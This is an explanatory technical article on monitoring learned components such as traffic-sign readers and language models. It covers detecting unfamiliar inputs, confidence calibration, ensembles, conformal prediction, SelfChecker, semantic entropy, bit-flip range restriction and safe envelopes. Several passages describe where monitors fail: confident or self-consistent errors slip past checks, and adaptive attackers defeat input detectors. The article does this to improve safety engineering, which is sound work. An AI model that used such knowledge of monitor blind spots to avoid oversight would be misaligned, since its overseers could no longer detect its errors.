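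These figures understate the rate of false alarms. Ten video frames of the same sign are almost identical, so they carry much less information than ten independent images, and ordinary variation between streets will often exceed the threshold. Repeating the test at every frame also creates many more chances of a false alarm. Even a real shift can be harmless. For example, a car that leaves town for the motorway encounters a different mix of signs but may read each of them as well as before, although SafeML's grouping by label removes part of this effect. An alarm also has to apply to the conditions as a whole, because the test can't identify which images in a window the classifier misread.

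### Learning the effect of haze and blur

All three methods measure departure from the training data and leave open how much harm a departure does. In 2024, Vardal and colleagues tried to learn this directly. They took 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs, on which a classifier was 98% accurate, and degraded them with haze and blur. To simulate haze, they mixed each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

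x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only haze remains. For blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They used five levels of each effect, limiting ε to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to keep the images realistic. Combining the levels gave 25 versions of the collection, or 102,750 images.

The researchers then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and used it to assign a driving mode. Accuracy was at least 70% on 15 versions, which they labelled normal operation. It was between 40% and 70% on seven, which called for a lower top speed, and below 40% on the other three, where the car should stop or hand over to a person. They trained a second neural network to predict the right mode from a single image, and it chose correctly for 92% of the test images.

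That is much better than the 60% it would have scored by always choosing normal operation, but it doesn't measure how many errors the monitor catches. Every image in a version carries the same label, so in a version with 75% accuracy, the quarter of images that are misread still count as normal. The monitor also receives only the image, not the classifier's answer. Vardal and colleagues intend it to predict the risk of an individual output, which would make it self-checking, but it has learned to recognise a level of haze and blur, so in practice it is self-monitoring with thresholds based on performance.

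The test was also easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before setting a fifth of them aside for testing, so the training set will nearly always have included other versions of the same photograph, with the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. The result therefore doesn't show how the monitor would respond to snow, glare or haze over half the image. They present the experiment as a demonstration of the process and plan to look at uneven degradation next. They also stress that the choice of labels matters. Stricter limits would produce more false warnings, and people may ignore or switch off a monitor that warns too often.

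### One alarm or several in a row

The designer of any monitor must decide whether a single unusual reading is enough to trigger a response. Kaakai and Raffi argue that one reading often need not trigger a response, because in a well-designed system no single failure leads directly to an accident, so one wrong answer is usually tolerable. A component that keeps failing is more dangerous, because other faults have more time to occur alongside it. They propose monitors on three timescales: the present reading, a window of the recent past that could reveal an oscillating output, and a short projection of the current trend. They report results only for the present reading. Vardal and colleagues likewise suggest requiring several high-risk images before issuing a warning.

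Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor processes ten images a second and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, independently of each other. If one flag is enough, there is a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the monitor needs three flags in a row, there is one about every 14 minutes. Suppose it also flags 80% of images in fog. The average wait for the alarm then rises from 1.3 images to 4.8, which takes about half a second. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much time the system has to react.

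Consecutive readings are rarely independent. A strip of tape on the lens that doesn't affect the classifier will trigger a flag in every frame, so waiting for three frames doesn't prevent the false alarm. Requiring flags to persist filters out only intermittent false alarms, and it also misses brief errors. If the car reads a sign once, from a single blurred frame, there is no second flag to wait for. A component that gives isolated answers, such as a diagnosis from a single scan, needs a threshold on one input.

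### Are unfamiliar inputs the ones the component gets wrong?

Most self-monitoring is based on the assumption that a component is reliable on inputs like its training data and unreliable on others. Guérin and colleagues argue that this assumption is too weak a basis for a monitor. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and say that a monitor should reject any input outside that scope, whether or not it resembles the training data.

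Their first objection is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened the images in a standard test set by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and at a factor of four it fell to 38%. These figures don't establish the factor at which the images become out-of-distribution. Accuracy is easier to define, because you can count the wrong answers on any labelled collection.

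The more serious objection is that detecting every unfamiliar image would not catch all of a network's errors, even if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar were settled. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it with two networks on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, altered conditions and deliberate attacks. With new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. Under altered conditions and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

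The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and they may be much rarer in operation than in such a test. Suppose the sign reader processes 10,000 signs, of which 100 are of a kind it has no label for. It gets those 100 wrong and also misreads 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 signs. A perfect novelty detector would catch 100 of the 595 errors, or 17%.

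Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on what they measured. For example, an activation-range monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the comparison of how well monitors detected unfamiliar inputs. A designer who picks a monitor from a leaderboard for out-of-distribution detection may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

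Later work has largely accepted the point. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitoring thresholds, counts a rejection as correct only if the classifier was wrong. Vardal and colleagues cite the argument to explain why they label images by performance. Guérin and colleagues show that perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would not be enough, and Li and colleagues show that existing methods are also far from perfect. Li and colleagues also warn against sacrificing robustness to improve detection. Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

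Dario and colleagues give unfamiliarity a smaller role alongside other checks. Their reply is hardly independent, since they include three of the four people who made the original argument, but it provides useful data. The table compares their monitor of image statistics, which rejects an image if any one statistic is extreme, with their activation boxes. For each monitor, it shows the share of all images rejected and the share of the runway detector's errors caught, both calculated from their results. Random rejection would make the two shares equal.

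| Test images | Detector's error rate | Image statistics: rejected / errors caught | Activation boxes: rejected / errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

On ordinary images, the image statistics were no better than chance at picking out errors, as the critics would expect. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the statistics looked no more unusual. The activation boxes did better on ordinary images, but under strong noise they caught a smaller share of errors than random rejection would have. In that case, only the image statistics protected the system, and they did so by rejecting everything. The two monitors fail under different conditions, which is the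 best argument for using both, though neither helped against the blur.

The activation boxes may have failed under noise because a monitor that reads a component's internal values can detect a change only if those values respond to it. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves a version of this for learned models that predict how a system will respond to a control input. Suppose a control differs by d from one seen in demonstrations, and the true response changes by at least m·d while the model's prediction changes by at most L·d, with L smaller than m. If the prediction was accurate for the demonstrated control, its error for the new one is at least (m − L)·d. The monitor's score, computed from the prediction, rises by at most K·L·d, where K is the score's sensitivity to the prediction. A smaller L therefore raises the minimum error while lowering the limit on how much the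 score can rise. With m = 1, L = 0.1 and K = 1, a deviation of 5 gives an error of at least 4.5 but raises the score by no more than 0.5.

There is still a case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the component would have got right. Nobody validated the component for them, and Hodge and colleagues note that one can't assume that safety guarantees hold outside the operational design domain. On this view, a correct answer in heavy fog is luck, and a system should not rely on it. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle. In their heavy fog, it meant rejecting two thirds of all images because of their image statistics, even though the detector had found the runway. The principle is harder to defend in light fog, where the detector did almost as well as in clear air and the monitor rejected 40% of the images without singling out the ones the detector got wrong. Engineers would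 probably do better to validate the detector in light fog and widen the monitor's limits to match.

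## Self-checking: judging each answer before it is used

A monitor of operating conditions misses most of the wrong answers a component gives on ordinary inputs. A self-check examines each answer individually. It has no correct label for comparison, so it must rely on other evidence, and the oldest source is a second copy of the component.

### Two copies of one component

In a two-out-of-two system, two units process the same input, and a comparator withholds the result if their outputs differ. *FitAct* (2021), a paper on protecting neural networks against hardware faults, gives Tesla's self-driving cars as an example of this duplication. Duplication has a high overhead, and the paper mentions variants that reduce this by duplicating only the most vulnerable computations.

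Comparing two identical networks can reveal a hardware fault but not a learned mistake, because a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) gave a digit-reading network one image 10,000 times and got the same output every time. They didn't test an identical pair because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors.

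If a network misreads a sign, a plausibility check might detect the error, but comparing its output with that of an identical network will not. This reverses a common ranking of safety mechanisms. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, cite an estimate that plausibility checks detect only about 95% of failures, and recommend more robust designs, such as a dual self-checking pair, for systems that must detect them all.

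### Highest probability and entropy

The cheapest evidence about an answer is the classifier's own output. Its last layer produces a raw score z for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A self-check can compare the highest probability with a threshold. It can also use entropy, which takes all the labels into account:

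H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, if K labels share it equally. Dividing by ln K gives a scale from 0 to 1. For a sign reader with three labels:

| Prediction | "Stop" | "Give way" | "Speed limit 80" | Highest probability | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Undecided | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
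| Two candidates | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| One leader, two rivals | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The system would release only the first answer if it required the highest probability to be at least 0.8, or the entropy to be at most 0.5. The last two rows have the same highest probability but different entropies. Neither measure reflects how dangerous it would be to confuse the labels.

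The highest probability and the entropy take almost no time to compute, but they may add little to other evidence. Zoppi and colleagues built a wrapper called SPROUT, which calculates eleven uncertainty measures for a classifier's answer and feeds them to a second classifier that predicts whether the answer is wrong. They trained it on 29 datasets, mostly tables of measurements such as network traffic, and tested it on four others. The highest probability accounted for 2.7% of the weight in SPROUT's decisions and entropy for 3.6%. Five measures of how well additional classifiers agreed with the first one or with each other accounted for 87%.

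SPROUT's results varied widely. One simple classifier was wrong on 22.63% of the inputs in a dataset, and SPROUT caught every error while withholding 22.64% of the answers, so it withheld almost no correct ones. With another classifier and dataset, it caught only half of the errors, and four in ten of the answers it withheld were correct. The weights are a rough guide to each measure's importance, since overlapping measures share weight. The tests included no network designed specifically for images.

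### Confident errors and calibration

A component's confidence score can be high even when its answer is wrong. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) examined the mistakes of a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. The highest probability was above 0.7 in 75% of them and above 0.8 in 63%, so a threshold of 0.8 would have let 63% of the errors through. Doran and Reif tried a threshold on the gap between the best and second-best labels, which reduced errors only marginally and increased omissions.

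Calibration is meant to make scores match how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct, 60% of those with a score of 0.6, and so on. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T on held-out labelled data so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy as closely as possible. For example, with raw scores of (3, 0, 0), raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the highest probability from 0.91 to 0.69 but doesn't change the winning label.

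Calibrated confidence scores let designers derive a threshold from the harm done by wrong answers and omissions. Suppose an omission does 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer does 50. Releasing an answer that is right with probability p then has an expected harm of 50(1 − p), so the system should release the answer only if p is above 0.98. If the scores are too high, the system will release answers that it should withhold.

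Xiao and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't separate errors from correct predictions, because it leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged. This is right when there are only two labels, since changing the temperature T then also preserves the order of confidence between inputs. With three or more labels, that order can change. For example, an image with raw scores (3, 0, 0) has higher confidence than one with (2, 0, −10) at T = 1 (0.91 against 0.88), but lower confidence at T = 2 (0.69 against 0.73). Xiao and colleagues themselves cite work that combined temperature scaling with image preprocessing to make the highest probability better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

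Still, engineers choose T to correct averages, and any improvement in the ranking is incidental. A sign reader with 95% accuracy that gave every answer a score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Confident errors also remain after calibration. Out of 1,000 answers with a calibrated score of 0.98, about 20 are wrong, and the system can't identify them from their scores. Calibration also depends on conditions being like those in the calibration data, so scores calibrated in clear weather may be too high in fog.

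### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) lists several ways to make the members differ, including giving them different architectures, subsets of the training data and initial parameter values. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that an ensemble can detect an error when one member disagrees with the others, and can handle it by combining their outputs.

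An ensemble can expose some confident errors. Suppose three models read a stop sign and give "stop" probabilities of 0.04, 0.95 and 0.93, with the remaining probability on "speed limit 80". All three are confident, but the first is wrong. The average probability for "stop" is 0.64, so requiring an average of at least 0.8 would withhold the answer, while a majority vote would release "stop".

This check depends on the members making different mistakes. Doran and Reif measured this for pairs of networks on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The table shows how different partners would have helped their simplest convolutional network, which misread 42 images. The figures are calculated from their published percentages, except those for the identical copy, which they didn't test.

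| Partner | Partner's own errors | Errors caught | Correct answers withheld | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 42 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Same design, two bits per activation instead of one | 49 | 21 | 25 | 21 |
| Fully connected network | 160 | 23 | 135 | 19 |

The fully connected network differs more from the first network than the similar partner does, but it caught only two more errors and rejected more than five times as many correct answers. Because it is less accurate, many of its disagreements with the first network come from its own mistakes.

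If the two convolutional networks had failed independently, they would both have been wrong on about 0.2 images out of 10,000. In fact, they gave the same wrong digit for 21. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the improvement achieved by voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. By the same reasoning, this pair achieved about half of the expected improvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models brought less than half of the expected gain for AI-written programs.

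Voting can still help when versions are only partly independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran AI-written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three versions failed on 131. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, but at the 95th percentile the figures were 429 and 419. Voting protected against the very bad versions but did almost nothing about what looks like a fault common to many versions.

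The older theory of diverse designs explains why the technique is hard to apply to learned components. According to *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), a catalogue for very large computers, it suits a system with a well-defined specification, assumes that the versions are independent, and doesn't apply when errors come from the inputs. A sign reader has no complete specification, and fog is a problem with the input. Delseny and colleagues add that the kind of diversity has to match the kind of fault. Different hardware guards against hardware failures, and a different software framework guards against bugs in the framework, but only a different type of model addresses the model's own weaknesses.

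Another check varies the input and leaves the network unchanged. Doran and Reif rotated the 11 images of the digit 8 that one network had misclassified. At about 340 degrees, equivalent to a turn of about 20 degrees in the opposite direction, the network classified ten of them correctly. It usually still classified images correctly after a turn of 10 degrees either way if it had done so before the turn. A system could therefore withhold an answer that changes when the image is turned slightly. The experiment is very small, though, and doesn't show how many correct answers such a rule would withhold.

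### Assertions about the answer

An assertion is a condition that a correct answer has to meet. Salay and Czarnecki observe that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but a partial specification is possible, for example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. If a run-time check finds that an input violates a stated precondition, the system should not trust the output. If the check finds that the output contradicts a stated postcondition, the output is wrong.

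Video provides more conditions to check, because the scene changes little in a tenth of a second. As a car approaches a junction, the same sign appears in many successive frames. Its label should stay the same, its image should grow, and it should not vanish for one frame and then return. If the sign reader outputs "stop", "stop", "speed limit 80", "stop", the check withholds the third answer, even if its score was 0.98.

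Assertions can therefore catch confident errors, but only those that break a rule. If fog makes the network misread a sign as "speed limit 80" in every frame, the labels are consistent and a consistency check misses the error. The check must also match each sign to the same sign in the next frame, and two signs on one post can cause a false alarm. The 95% that Dantas and Nigam cite for plausibility checks is an estimate for safety patterns in general. For learned components, the share will depend on how much of the task engineers can put into rules.

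### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the correct one. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the procedure, which works with any trained model:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
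2. Calculate the score of the correct label for each of n calibration examples, which are labelled and were not part of the training data.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The confident prediction in the earlier table gives the set {"stop"}, and the undecided one gives {"stop", "give way"}. A self-check can release an answer when the set contains exactly one label and withhold it otherwise.

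The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. The correct label of the new input also has a score, which makes 100 scores in all. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 95 with a probability of 95%, and in that case it doesn't exceed the threshold. This proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to models that process both images and text, notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence.

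This limits the residual error of a self-check. A wrong answer is released only when the set contains a single, incorrect label, which on average happens for at most 5% of all inputs. The error rate among released answers can be higher. If only 60% of the sets contain a single label and all the misses are among them, 8.3% of the released answers are wrong.

A poor model meets the guarantee by producing large sets, which lead to many omissions. A small calibration set has the same effect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the set includes every possible label whenever (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) is greater than 1, where α is the allowed miss rate and n is the number of calibration examples. For a miss rate of one in a thousand, a calibration set with fewer than 999 examples is therefore useless.

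*Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), which proposes the method for particle physics, specifies that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new input. But an engineer has only one calibration set, and the true rate at which prediction sets contain the correct label varies between calibration sets. With α = 0.05, the standard deviation of this rate is about 2.2 percentage points for 99 independent calibration examples and about 0.7 for 999. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee because an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor results for every later patient. It favours a less well-known guarantee that applies to the particular calibration set in use. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) likewise distinguishes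 the standard version, which holds only on average, from stricter ones.

Averaging over inputs is a greater problem for safety. Suppose 90% of the calibration images are clear and 10% are foggy. The sets could contain the correct label for 99% of the clear images but only 59% of the foggy ones, and the average would still be 95%. If a wet autumn then raises the share of foggy images to half, the average falls to 79%. The theorem no longer applies, because the autumn images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Successive video frames of one sign are not exchangeable with images from many different streets either. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have labelled foggy images, but not for conditions they failed to foresee.

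### SelfChecker: comparing the layers with the answer

To find better evidence inside the network, Xiao and colleagues developed SelfChecker (2021), which compares what the layers indicate with the final label. Earlier research had found that an intermediate layer sometimes holds the information for the correct answer, but later layers turn it into a wrong one.

To prepare it, engineers run the training images through the finished network and record each layer's outputs. For each layer and label, they estimate a probability density, in effect by placing a small bell curve on every recorded value and adding the curves up. For a new image, each layer's inferred label is the one whose density is highest at that layer's output. A search on separate validation images then selects the combination of layers that best predicts mistakes for each final label. In one test with 625 errors, the selected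 layers caught 317, while a vote among all layers caught 209 but raised fewer false alarms.

In operation, SelfChecker flags a possible error if most of the selected layers indicate a label different from the network's answer. In one example, the network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1, while its three layers indicated 1, 6 and 6. A second vote, using layers and weights chosen for this purpose, then produces a replacement label. If this label matches the network's answer, SelfChecker drops the alarm. The second vote can also raise an alarm that the first one missed. In one test, this step reduced false alarms from 323 to 91, while correct alarms fell only from 402 to 376.

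Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on four standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and two sets of everyday objects), with networks of 8 to 20 layers. On average it raised an alarm for 60.56% of the wrong answers and 2.04% of the correct ones. Another method, Dissector, caught almost as many errors but raised more false alarms. The comparison doesn't include the check that needs the least computation, a plain threshold on the highest probability, so it doesn't show how much the internal layers add to that check.

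For example, the 16-layer network misclassified 783 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. SelfChecker caught about 386 of these errors and withheld about 107 correct answers, which reduced the error rate among the released answers from 7.8% to 4.2%. This is a real improvement with few correct answers lost, but the remaining error rate is still far too high for a safety-critical function.

Using the replacement labels helped much less than withholding answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the collections with ten labels and fell by about 0.65 points on the one with 100 labels, which had only 100 validation images per label. Xiao and colleagues found that replacement helped only when there were more than 200 validation images per label.

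Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on two networks that steer a simulated car, where it had to detect unusually large steering errors. For one network it caught 201 of 203, but its published scores imply about 400 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms were justified. The check took 35 milliseconds per image on average for the classifiers and more than 60 for the steering networks, where it analyses 32 frames before raising an alarm. They considered this too slow for real-time driving. SelfChecker also requires access to the network's internal values and assumes that the training and validation images resemble those in operation.

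### Agreement and self-assessment in language models

A language model can express one answer in many ways, so a check on agreement has to compare meanings. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If 15 samples fall into three groups of five, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 12 agree and the other three share a different answer, it is about 0.50. If all 15 agree, it is 0. When the entropy is too high, the system omits its answer, which for language models is usually called abstaining.

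Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this method can't catch. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested several kinds of check on four language models, using trivia and science questions. The table shows the AUROC ranges, where 0.5 is chance.

| Evidence | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
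|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal values | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus internal values of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. It often scored below chance on self-consistent errors because they have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary. To get the model's own estimate, Tan and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. This did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, but in the worst case it was barely better than chance. The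 small networks in the last two rows had the advantage of training on labelled questions from the same collection they were tested on. When trained on the other collection instead, the version that used only the model's own internal values scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

A stricter threshold can't solve the problem. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 errors are self-consistent. Even a rule that requires all samples to agree will release those 40, so its error-detection coverage can't exceed 60%. Larger models may not help either. In two families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The models date from 2024, so this trend may not hold for current ones.

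Agreement also takes the most computation of these signals. Generating 15 samples plus the original answer takes about 16 times the work of generating one. Comparing every pair of these 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, and Tan and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent only if each implied the other, which doubles the tests to 240. A deployed check could use fewer samples, but its score would be coarser. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not computation. Asking the model about its own answer takes one short extra query, and reading its internal values takes very little computation.

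In the study's most effective remedy, a second language model reads the first model's answer while a small network examines the second model's internal values. Tan and colleagues tried this because confident mistakes often differ between models. A larger model from another developer consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one 14-billion-parameter model made self-consistent errors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two models fail independently, since even 9.6% may be far more than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that errors become more strongly correlated as models become more capable. If so, pairs of the strongest models would have the least diverse errors.

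Even a small second model improved the check. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, the check based on its own internal values had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in science questions. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. When Tan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter second model from the same family as the first, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's internal values.

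## Self-protecting: limiting what may enter, pass through or leave the component

A self-check can miss a wrong answer that looks right. A self-protecting mechanism enforces a limit without judging the answer. For example, capping a car's speed at 50 km/h in towns also works against confident errors, but only those that would take the car above 50. The cap is much easier to verify than the classifier because it needs only a few lines of ordinary code.

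### Limits at the input

The simplest input guards are validity checks. For the sign reader, engineers could require each image to have the expected resolution, brightness values between 0 and 255, and a time stamp less than 0.1 seconds old. These checks catch a corrupted file or a frozen camera, but a foggy image passes all three. Without the checks, the network would still produce a label for a faulty input, because it does so for any array of numbers of the right size.

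Other input guards screen for deliberate manipulation. Typically, a second model scores each input, and the guard rejects those that score too high. Attackers who know how a detector works have often defeated it, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as typical of such defences. Because attackers, unlike natural conditions such as fog, can adapt to a detector, its detection rate on known attacks is a poor predictor of its rate on new ones.

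### Limits on internal values

Cosmic radiation, alpha particles and electromagnetic leakage can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips but typically can't correct several at once. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* that its overhead usually restricts it to selected blocks of memory.

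The effect of a flip depends on the bit. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its size is normally

1.f × 2^(E − 127),

where f stands for the fraction bits and E is the exponent bits read as a whole number. For a weight of 0.25, E is 125, or 01111101 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits adds 128 to E, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁶, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

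Suppose a neuron in the sign reader receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1. Its output should be 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3. After the flip in the first weight, it is about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If no output in this layer exceeded 6 during training, a range restriction can replace the huge value with 6 (clamping) or with 0 (zeroing). Let the final scores depend on this output, a, and on the output of an undamaged neuron, b = 4:

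- "stop" = 0.2a + b
- "speed limit 80" = 0.8a + 0.3b

| Case | a | "Stop" | "Speed limit 80" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1.3 | 4.26 | 2.24 | "stop" |
| Fault, no protection | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁷ | 1.4 × 10³⁸ | "speed limit 80" |
| Fault, clamping | 6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | "speed limit 80" |
| Fault, zeroing | 0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | "stop" |

Neither rule restores the true value of 1.3. Clamping leaves the damaged neuron at the largest value seen in training, which is enough to change the label here. Zeroing removes the neuron's influence, but would be worse than clamping if the neuron carried most of the evidence for the correct label.

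Geissler and colleagues tested both rules on three image classifiers. To set the limits, they ran about 143,000 training images through the networks and recorded the largest activation at each protected layer. They confirmed that no test image exceeded the limits when there were no faults, so the protection did not reduce accuracy. They then flipped one or ten random bits in the stored weights and classified 1,000 images, repeating this for 500 sets of flips. They counted silent errors, meaning images that the network classified correctly before the fault but misclassified after it without producing a warning sign such as an infinite value.

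| Network | Flipped bits | Silent errors, no protection | Clamping | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 10 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 1 | 10.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

Clamping did badly in two of the networks, probably because one damaged weight distorts many activations and clamping leaves them all at the maximum. It did much better against bit flips in individual neuron outputs. With ten such flips, clamping reduced silent errors from 32–40% to at most 2.7%, and zeroing reduced them to at most 0.4%.

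The rates without protection would be lower in practice, because the experiment targeted only the sign and exponent bits. When single bit flips in the weights were spread over all 32 bits, about 2% of images resulted in silent errors. In about 99% or more of these cases, at least one activation exceeded its limit. Comparing activations with their limits could therefore also raise an alarm, as observe-only activation monitors do.

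Geissler and colleagues also examined how dangerous the errors were, using traffic-camera images of 11 classes. They counted an error as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example if the network labelled a pedestrian as background. Ten flips in neuron outputs caused silent errors on 20.1% of the images, and three quarters of these were critical. Zeroing removed practically all of them.

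Range restriction needs little computation, no retraining and no second copy of the network. However, it does not correct mistakes the network learned in training. The network can mislabel a sign seen in fog while every activation stays within its limits. The limits also depend on the data used to set them, so an unusual but legitimate image could exceed them, and the rule would then alter a correct calculation.

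### Limits at the output

Engineers derive an output limit, or safe envelope, from a hazard. Salay and Czarnecki describe the procedure in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. Engineers identify hazards, set safety goals that address them, and refine the goals step by step into hardware and software requirements. For example, they can turn the hazard of following another vehicle too closely into an exact rule, because elementary mechanics gives the braking distances.

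Suppose a learned controller sets a car's acceleration. The car travels at speed v behind another vehicle at speed u. It continues at the same speed for t seconds before its brakes act, and then slows at a rate of b. If the vehicle ahead brakes at its maximum rate c, the car needs a gap of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

With v = 30 m/s (108 km/h), u = 25 m/s, t = 0.5 s, b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 15 + 75 − 39 = 51 metres.

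The rule compares the measured gap with d many times a second. If the gap is larger, the controller's command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the rule replaces the command with braking at 6 m/s². When the controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a gap of 60 metres, the car accelerates. When it requests the same at 51 metres, the car brakes. (Some designs switch to a backup controller at this point instead of replacing a single command.)

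The envelope's reliability depends on the braking rates and measured gap it uses. On a wet road that halves both braking rates, the minimum gap is 87 metres, so a rule designed for dry roads would let the car follow 36 metres too closely. Engineers can choose values that are safe in all permitted conditions or add a monitor that detects a wet road. The measured gap matters even more, because the rule will not trigger if the gap comes from a learned component that has failed to detect the vehicle ahead. A radar that measures distance without a learned model would avoid this dependence.

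### Guardauto: limits around whole components

*Guardauto*, a 2020 protection system for self-driving software, applies limits to whole components. It divides Autoware, an open-source driving system, into eight functions, such as sensing, localisation and path planning, and runs each in its own partition. A ninth partition holds the software that passes messages between them. The four functions most exposed to attack run in virtual machines, and the others run in lighter containers. Each partition can use at most 2 gigabytes of memory, so a runaway process in one cannot take all the memory from the others.

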